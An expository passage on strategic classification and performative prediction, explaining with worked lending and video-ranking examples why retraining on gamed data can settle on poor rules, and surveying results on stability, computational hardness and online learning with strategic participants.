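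Even with a fixed radius, the scorer may also be unable to learn from a limited number of records. In work on adversarial perturbations, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro describe a set of rules with VC dimension at most 1 from which no method can reliably pick a robust rule, even though every input can move by the same known distance. Filmus and colleagues borrowed the idea for their decimal codes from this result.

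## Why retraining does not restore the guarantee

When a scoring rule works worse in use than it did on past records, the scorer will usually collect new records and refit the rule. The new records reflect people's responses to a rule, which the past records lacked, but those people were responding to the old rule and will respond differently to the next one.

Suppose the lending bank publishes a threshold of 70, the best one for its applicants. Everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 raises it to exactly 70, which leaves a gap in the scores the bank sees. Everyone below the gap would default and everyone above it repays, so every threshold from 60 to 70 fits the new records perfectly. Some methods, including the support vector machine, put the boundary in the middle of the gap, at 65. If the bank publishes 65, everyone with a true score of 55 or more can reach it, and 5% of all applicants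 get loans they will not repay.

The bank could predict this only if it knew which applicants would add points to reach 65. Those between 55 and 60 could not profitably reach 70, so they did nothing. In the records, they look like any other defaulters.

### A threshold that climbs and stops

Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 60 and retrains after every round of applications. Each time, it picks the whole-number threshold with the fewest errors on the latest records, keeping the current one if there is a tie. Suppose also that it learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, which real banks seldom do.

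When the threshold is 60, all the defaulters with true scores of 50 or more appear at exactly 60. A threshold of 61 would exclude them and lose only the good borrowers between 60 and 61, so its error rate on these records is 1% instead of 10%. But once the bank publishes the new threshold, applicants with true scores between 51 and 61 raise their scores to 61, and the actual error rate is 9%.

| Threshold | Errors on the records used to choose it | Errors once published |
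|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 10% |
| 61 | 1% | 9% |
| 62 | 2% | 8% |
| 63 | 3% | 7% |
| 64 | 4% | 6% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% |

The threshold stops rising at 65. A tenth of all applicants now appear at exactly 65, and half of them will repay. A threshold of 66 would reject those good borrowers and a few more just above them, giving a 6% error rate on the records. A threshold of 70 would give a 10% error rate on the records, although it would make no errors if the bank published it.

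At this point, only part of the ordinary guarantee holds again. The error rate on the latest records equals the error rate in use, but the rule that does best on those records is still far from the best rule available.

### Stable and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced a general theory of such feedback, which they named performative prediction. Write $\theta$ for the numbers that define a rule, such as a threshold or a set of weights, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of features and outcomes after the scorer deploys it. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

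$$\theta_{\mathrm{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

It is performatively optimal if no other rule would do better once people had responded to that other rule:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The first formula compares all rules on the same data, while the second evaluates each rule on the data that results from using it. The bank's threshold of 65 is stable but not optimal, while 70 is both. In strategic classification, the optimal rule is the scorer's best first move in the Stackelberg game, and a stable rule corresponds to a Nash equilibrium between the scorer and the participants.

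The definitions also cover predictions that change outcomes. Suppose that, without any prediction, 70% of one group of borrowers would repay and 30% of another equally large group. Higher predicted repayment brings better loan terms, so each group's repayment rate moves further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the actual repayment rates exactly. The predictions with the lowest average squared error are about 83% and 17%, although the actual rates are then about 77% and 23%. The error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the exaggerated predictions make the outcomes themselves more predictable, which outweighs the loss from being wrong about the rates.

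A prediction that comes true is therefore not always the best one by the scorer's measure, and it may not be good for anyone else. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always make accurate predictions efficiently, however they influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a bank that expects everyone to default might charge such high interest that everyone does.

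### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues found a condition under which retraining leads to a stable rule from any starting point. It involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity $s$ limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the rule or the data change.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss has. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has a high $\gamma$, and its lowest point shifts little when the data change.

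If

$$\rho=\frac{s\,\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

then each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\rho$, so the rule closes in on it quickly. As Podimata notes, this approach assumes that the data shift smoothly with the rule and does not model what participants want.

A video site makes a simple example. Suppose it predicts how many hours people will watch a video, and promotes the video more when the prediction is higher. People would watch for 1 hour without promotion, and each predicted hour adds $s$ hours. Retraining replaces the prediction $\theta$ with $1+s\theta$. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is simply $s<1$. Starting from a prediction of 0:

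$$s=0.5:\quad 0,\ 1,\ 1.5,\ 1.75,\ 1.875,\ \dots\to 2$$

$$s=2:\quad 0,\ 1,\ 3,\ 7,\ 15,\ \dots\to\infty$$

At $s=1$ the prediction rises by 1 every time, and no stable prediction exists.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one part of the condition is missing. For example, if the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, the rule can jump between two extremes for ever, however weakly people respond. When the condition holds and the loss does not change too abruptly with the data, every stable rule lies close to the optimal one. Their theorem does not cover the lending bank, because the bank's loss is a count of errors, which changes in jumps and is not convex. This is why the bank could settle on a stable threshold so far from the best one.

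One simulation tested retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Each person shifted a feature in proportion to its weight in the rule. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the shifts were small, and never settled when they were large. The theorem guarantees settling only when this sensitivity to the rule is below about 0.02, and only one of the values tested, 0.01, was that low. A variant that adjusts the rule slightly in each round also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the values met the theorem's condition for it. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary for this kind of data. The theory also requires a number of records in each round that grows exponentially with the number of features.

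### Controlling strong feedback

A developer can increase $\gamma$ by adding a penalty for large predictions or weights, a common machine learning practice called regularization. With a large enough penalty, $\rho$ falls below 1 and retraining settles. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can be "destructive" because it may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and a part proportional to the model's own prediction. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, retraining the video site's model then gives

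$$\theta\ \to\ \frac{1+s\theta}{1+\lambda}$$

For $s=2$ and $\lambda=4$, the predictions are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching one third. A better video, which people would watch for 3 hours without promotion, ends up with a prediction of 1. The site ranks the two correctly, even though promotion influences viewing more than quality does.

The predictions themselves are badly wrong, and people watch the first video for 1.67 hours, five times as long as predicted. The penalty does not eliminate anything useful here, because without it the stable predictions would be −1 hour for the first video and −3 hours for the better one. Hardt also shows that the developer can undo the distortion without waiting for retraining to settle, by calculating both $s$ and the quality from three successive predictions.

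The correct ranking depends on promotion having the same effect on every video. Suppose that without promotion, people would watch one video for 1.2 hours and another for 1 hour, and that for each predicted hour, promotion adds 1 hour to the first and 2 hours to the second. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 0.3 and 0.33 hours, so the worse video ranks first.

Gaming does not fit Hardt's assumption well either. Everyone who shows a score of 65 repays when the lending bank's threshold is 60, but only half do when it is 65. The repayment rate at a given visible score therefore depends on the threshold and does not change in proportion to a prediction. A correct ranking would also not be enough, because a bank needs accurate risk estimates to decide whom to lend to and at what price.

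### Finding a stable rule can be too hard

When retraining moves away from a stable rule, another method might still find it. The video site, for example, could solve $\theta=1+2\theta$ directly. But in January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable rule is PPAD-complete when $\rho$ is just above 1, so an efficient method that works in general is unlikely to exist.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists does not provide a fast way to find it. The standard example is a vast network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. A path with a known start must end somewhere, because the network is finite and the path cannot loop back to its start, but following it step by step could take longer than the age of the universe. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Finding a Nash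 equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, so a fast method for finding stable rules would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria.

How far $\rho$ must exceed 1 for the problem to be hard depends on how exact the answer has to be. By the theorem's formula, at a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is hard once $\rho$ can be as large as 1.07. When $\rho$ is much closer to 1, fast methods exist, including some that work where plain retraining fails. The problem stays hard even with squared error and data that shift in proportion to the rule, because there are many weights that affect one another and must each stay within a fixed range.

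Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are computationally hard. If a scorer can learn about people's responses only by deploying a rule and seeing which rule retraining would produce next, then in the worst case the number of deployments needed to find a stable rule grows exponentially with the number of weights.

It is an open question whether stable rules are hard to find in ordinary strategic classification, and the researchers suspect that this case may be easier. Their proof that finding such rules is PPAD-hard covers only a version in which the scorer also influences the costs of manipulation, for instance through audits and penalties.

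Finding the optimal rule for a single deployment is NP-hard. Even finding a local optimum, a rule that no single change of verdict would improve, is PLS-hard. In every PLS problem, step-by-step improvement eventually reaches a local optimum, because there are finitely many solutions and none repeats, but it may take exponentially many steps.

The proof of PLS-hardness uses the problem of dividing people between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Each person becomes a set of features that the bank may accept or reject. Each quarrel becomes a group of good borrowers who can adopt the features of either person in the pair. Accepting either set of features lets these borrowers in, and accepting both lets in more defaulters but no more good borrowers, so the bank does best when it accepts exactly one. Moving a person to the other room corresponds to changing the bank's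 decision on one set of features, and a local optimum for the bank gives a local optimum for the rooms.

### Learning from one applicant at a time

A scorer can also update its rule after every participant, which researchers call online learning. They usually assume that an opponent chooses who arrives next, so their guarantees hold for any sequence of participants.

A manipulation graph records what each participant can do. Its points are sets of features, and a line joins two points if a participant can change one into the other. Write $k$ for the largest number of changes open to anyone. The scorer's Stackelberg regret after $T$ participants is

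$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_t(\Delta_{f_t}(x_t))\neq y_t\big]-\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[h(\Delta_h(x_t))\neq y_t\big]$$

The first sum counts the scorer's mistakes. The second counts the mistakes the best fixed rule in a set $H$ would have made if participants had responded to *that* rule.

If participants don't game the scorer and some rule in $H$ is perfect, the scorer can use the halving method, which takes a majority vote of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so with ten rules the method makes at most three mistakes.

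Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) show in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that this method can fail completely when people respond. Suppose there are ten kinds of certificate, and each of the bank's ten rules accepts people who show one particular kind. Good borrowers start with no certificate and can get any one of them. Defaulters hold a certificate of a wrong kind and can only hide it. Each certificate satisfies only one rule, so a majority of the rules always votes to reject, and the bank rejects everybody. Good borrowers then have no reason to get a certificate, and the bank wrongly rejects them. Under any one of the ten rules, a good borrower would have obtained the certificate it accepts and been approved. The bank therefore cannot eliminate any of the rules, and it makes the same mistake with every good borrower who applies.

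The bank can fix this by accepting any features that at least $1/(k+2)$ of the remaining rules accept. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share of those rules, so the bank makes at most $(k+2)\ln|H|$ mistakes, where $|H|$ is the initial number of rules. In the example, the bank starts by accepting all ten certificates and stops accepting a certificate when someone holding it defaults. It makes at most nine mistakes, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer.

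The bank can make far fewer mistakes by announcing one of the remaining certificates at random for each applicant. A defaulter is then accepted only when the draw matches the certificate they hold. The bank can eliminate that certificate either way, since a rejected defaulter has no reason to hide it. The expected number of mistakes is at most $\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac12$, or about two.

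*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proves that randomness cannot always help this much. In its construction, a defaulter can get every certificate except the right one. Any wrong rule therefore accepts the defaulter, and the bank sees only the certificate it asked for, so each mistake eliminates just one rule. With 100 certificates, a bank that uses only its candidate rules makes about 50 mistakes on average. Accepting everyone could reveal the defaulter's original features, but the construction includes other applicants who cause errors if the bank does this too often.

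The general bound uses the Littlestone dimension $d$ of the rules. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any non-random learner when nobody changes features and one of the rules is perfect. For 1,024 possible thresholds it is 10, because the opponent can keep sending an applicant whom half of the remaining thresholds would accept, and declare the bank's verdict wrong each time. Hutton and colleagues show that, for some graphs and rules, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least of order

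$$\min\big\{\sqrt{Td},\ dk\big\}$$

After enough applicants, the bound is therefore proportional to the number of possible manipulations, even for a learner that uses randomness.

### What rejections reveal

The same researchers show, however, that a scorer with no perfect rule can achieve regret as low as order $\sqrt{T\log|H|}$ if it is free to use a rule outside $H$ that accepts everyone. No better rate is possible even when nobody games the scoring.

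Their method solves part of the problem that makes ordinary retraining fail. People change their features only to be accepted, so anyone the bank rejects must be showing their original features. If the bank has announced that it will accept everyone, nobody changes anything. In both cases the bank can calculate how every rule in $H$ would have judged that person. The method gives each rule a weight, updates the weights in these cases, and accepts everyone just often enough to keep collecting this information.

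Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 applicants and 1,000 rules, the new bound is about 260 extra mistakes, compared with about 2,000 for the earlier method of Ahmadi and colleagues. Any scorer limited to the rules in $H$ makes at least about 1,260 in the worst case.

The bank with a lending threshold of 65 could use the same idea. If it told one applicant in a hundred in advance that they would get a loan whatever their score, it would see those applicants' true scores and could work out that a threshold of 70 is better. About 60% of these loans would go to defaulters, which is 0.6 per 100 applicants, compared with the 5 that the threshold of 65 causes. The bank would still need to know what it costs an applicant to raise their score by a point, because Hutton and colleagues assume that the scorer knows the manipulation graph. They also assume that the scorer learns the true label of everyone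 it rejects.

### Why revealing the random draw helps

A scorer that picks its rule at random can reveal the rule before participants respond or afterwards. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that waiting can be much worse for the scorer. Its regret may grow in proportion to the number of participants if they know only the probabilities when they respond, whereas regret per participant can shrink towards zero if they see the drawn rule first.

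For example, if the bank uses the accept-everyone rule with a hidden probability of 1%, applicants still gain by changing their features for the other 99% of cases, so the bank learns nothing about their original features. If the bank announces that it is using the rule, the applicants concerned leave their features unchanged. The opponent must still choose the next applicant before the draw, so the bank keeps the main benefit of randomness.

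Secrecy was essential in the earlier example, where a bank tossed a coin to decide whether to check a rent record or a tax record, because a defaulter who knew the result would have forged only the record being checked. That bank already knew which records good borrowers and defaulters had, so it needed only to deter forgery. The online scorer has to find out which rule works, and it learns most from people who have no reason to change their features. In practice, a scorer may want both, and would have to decide how much deterrence to give up for information.

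### Participants who look ahead

All these guarantees assume that each participant responds as well as possible to the current rule. Someone who deals with the scorer repeatedly may do better by temporarily accepting a low score. Suppose a business with a true score of 62 applies for a loan every month. At a threshold of 70, it pays 8 to raise its score and gets a loan worth 10, for a gain of 2. If it stays at 62 for one month and is rejected, a bank that retrains on the result may lower the threshold. With a threshold of 62 or below, the business would gain the full 10 each month. One applicant among thousands has little influence on the rule, so this matters most for large participants, such as a spammer who runs many sites.

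Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the scorer react more slowly. Suppose a participant values each future round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, and could earn at most 1 in any round. If the scorer waits

$$D=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

rounds before it uses what it has seen, no participant will give up more than $\varepsilon$ in a round to mislead it. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the delay is 6 rounds if $\delta=0.5$ and 47 if $\delta=0.9$. A bank that updates monthly would have to wait nearly four years for the more patient participants.

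The scorer also needs a learning method that tolerates slightly wrong responses. For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so regret per round still shrinks, but more slowly than in the best results for participants who do not look ahead. Their method for this case also requires the scorer to know how patient participants are.

### Slow and imperfect responses

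People may also need time to learn about a new rule. When the lending bank raises its cutoff from 60 to 61, applicants who have not heard of the change still raise their scores to 60, and the bank rejects them. Its error rate is only 1% at first, so it may conclude that retraining has worked. The rate rises to 9% once applicants learn of the change and adjust. Zrnic and colleagues studied scorers and participants who adapt at different speeds. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, that study showed that learning can become more stable if the rule and the data change on clearly different timescales.

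*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan et al.) replaces the perfect best response with a noisy one. Even a simple departure from perfect responses can keep retraining from settling. Suppose a fifth of the lending bank's applicants never change their scores, and the rest respond as before. The bank again starts with a threshold of 60 and climbs to 64, but it does not stay there. By then its records include applicants who kept their true scores between 60 and 64 and were rejected, though they would have repaid. On those records a threshold of 60 makes the fewest errors, so the bank returns to 60 and the cycle begins again. Its error rate averages 6.8%, while a permanent threshold of 70 would give 2%.

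A bank that started with a threshold of 70 would not stay there either. It would see that it was rejecting a fifth of the good borrowers between 60 and 70, and that a threshold of 60 would produce no errors on its latest records. Once it published the threshold of 60, its error rate would be 8%.
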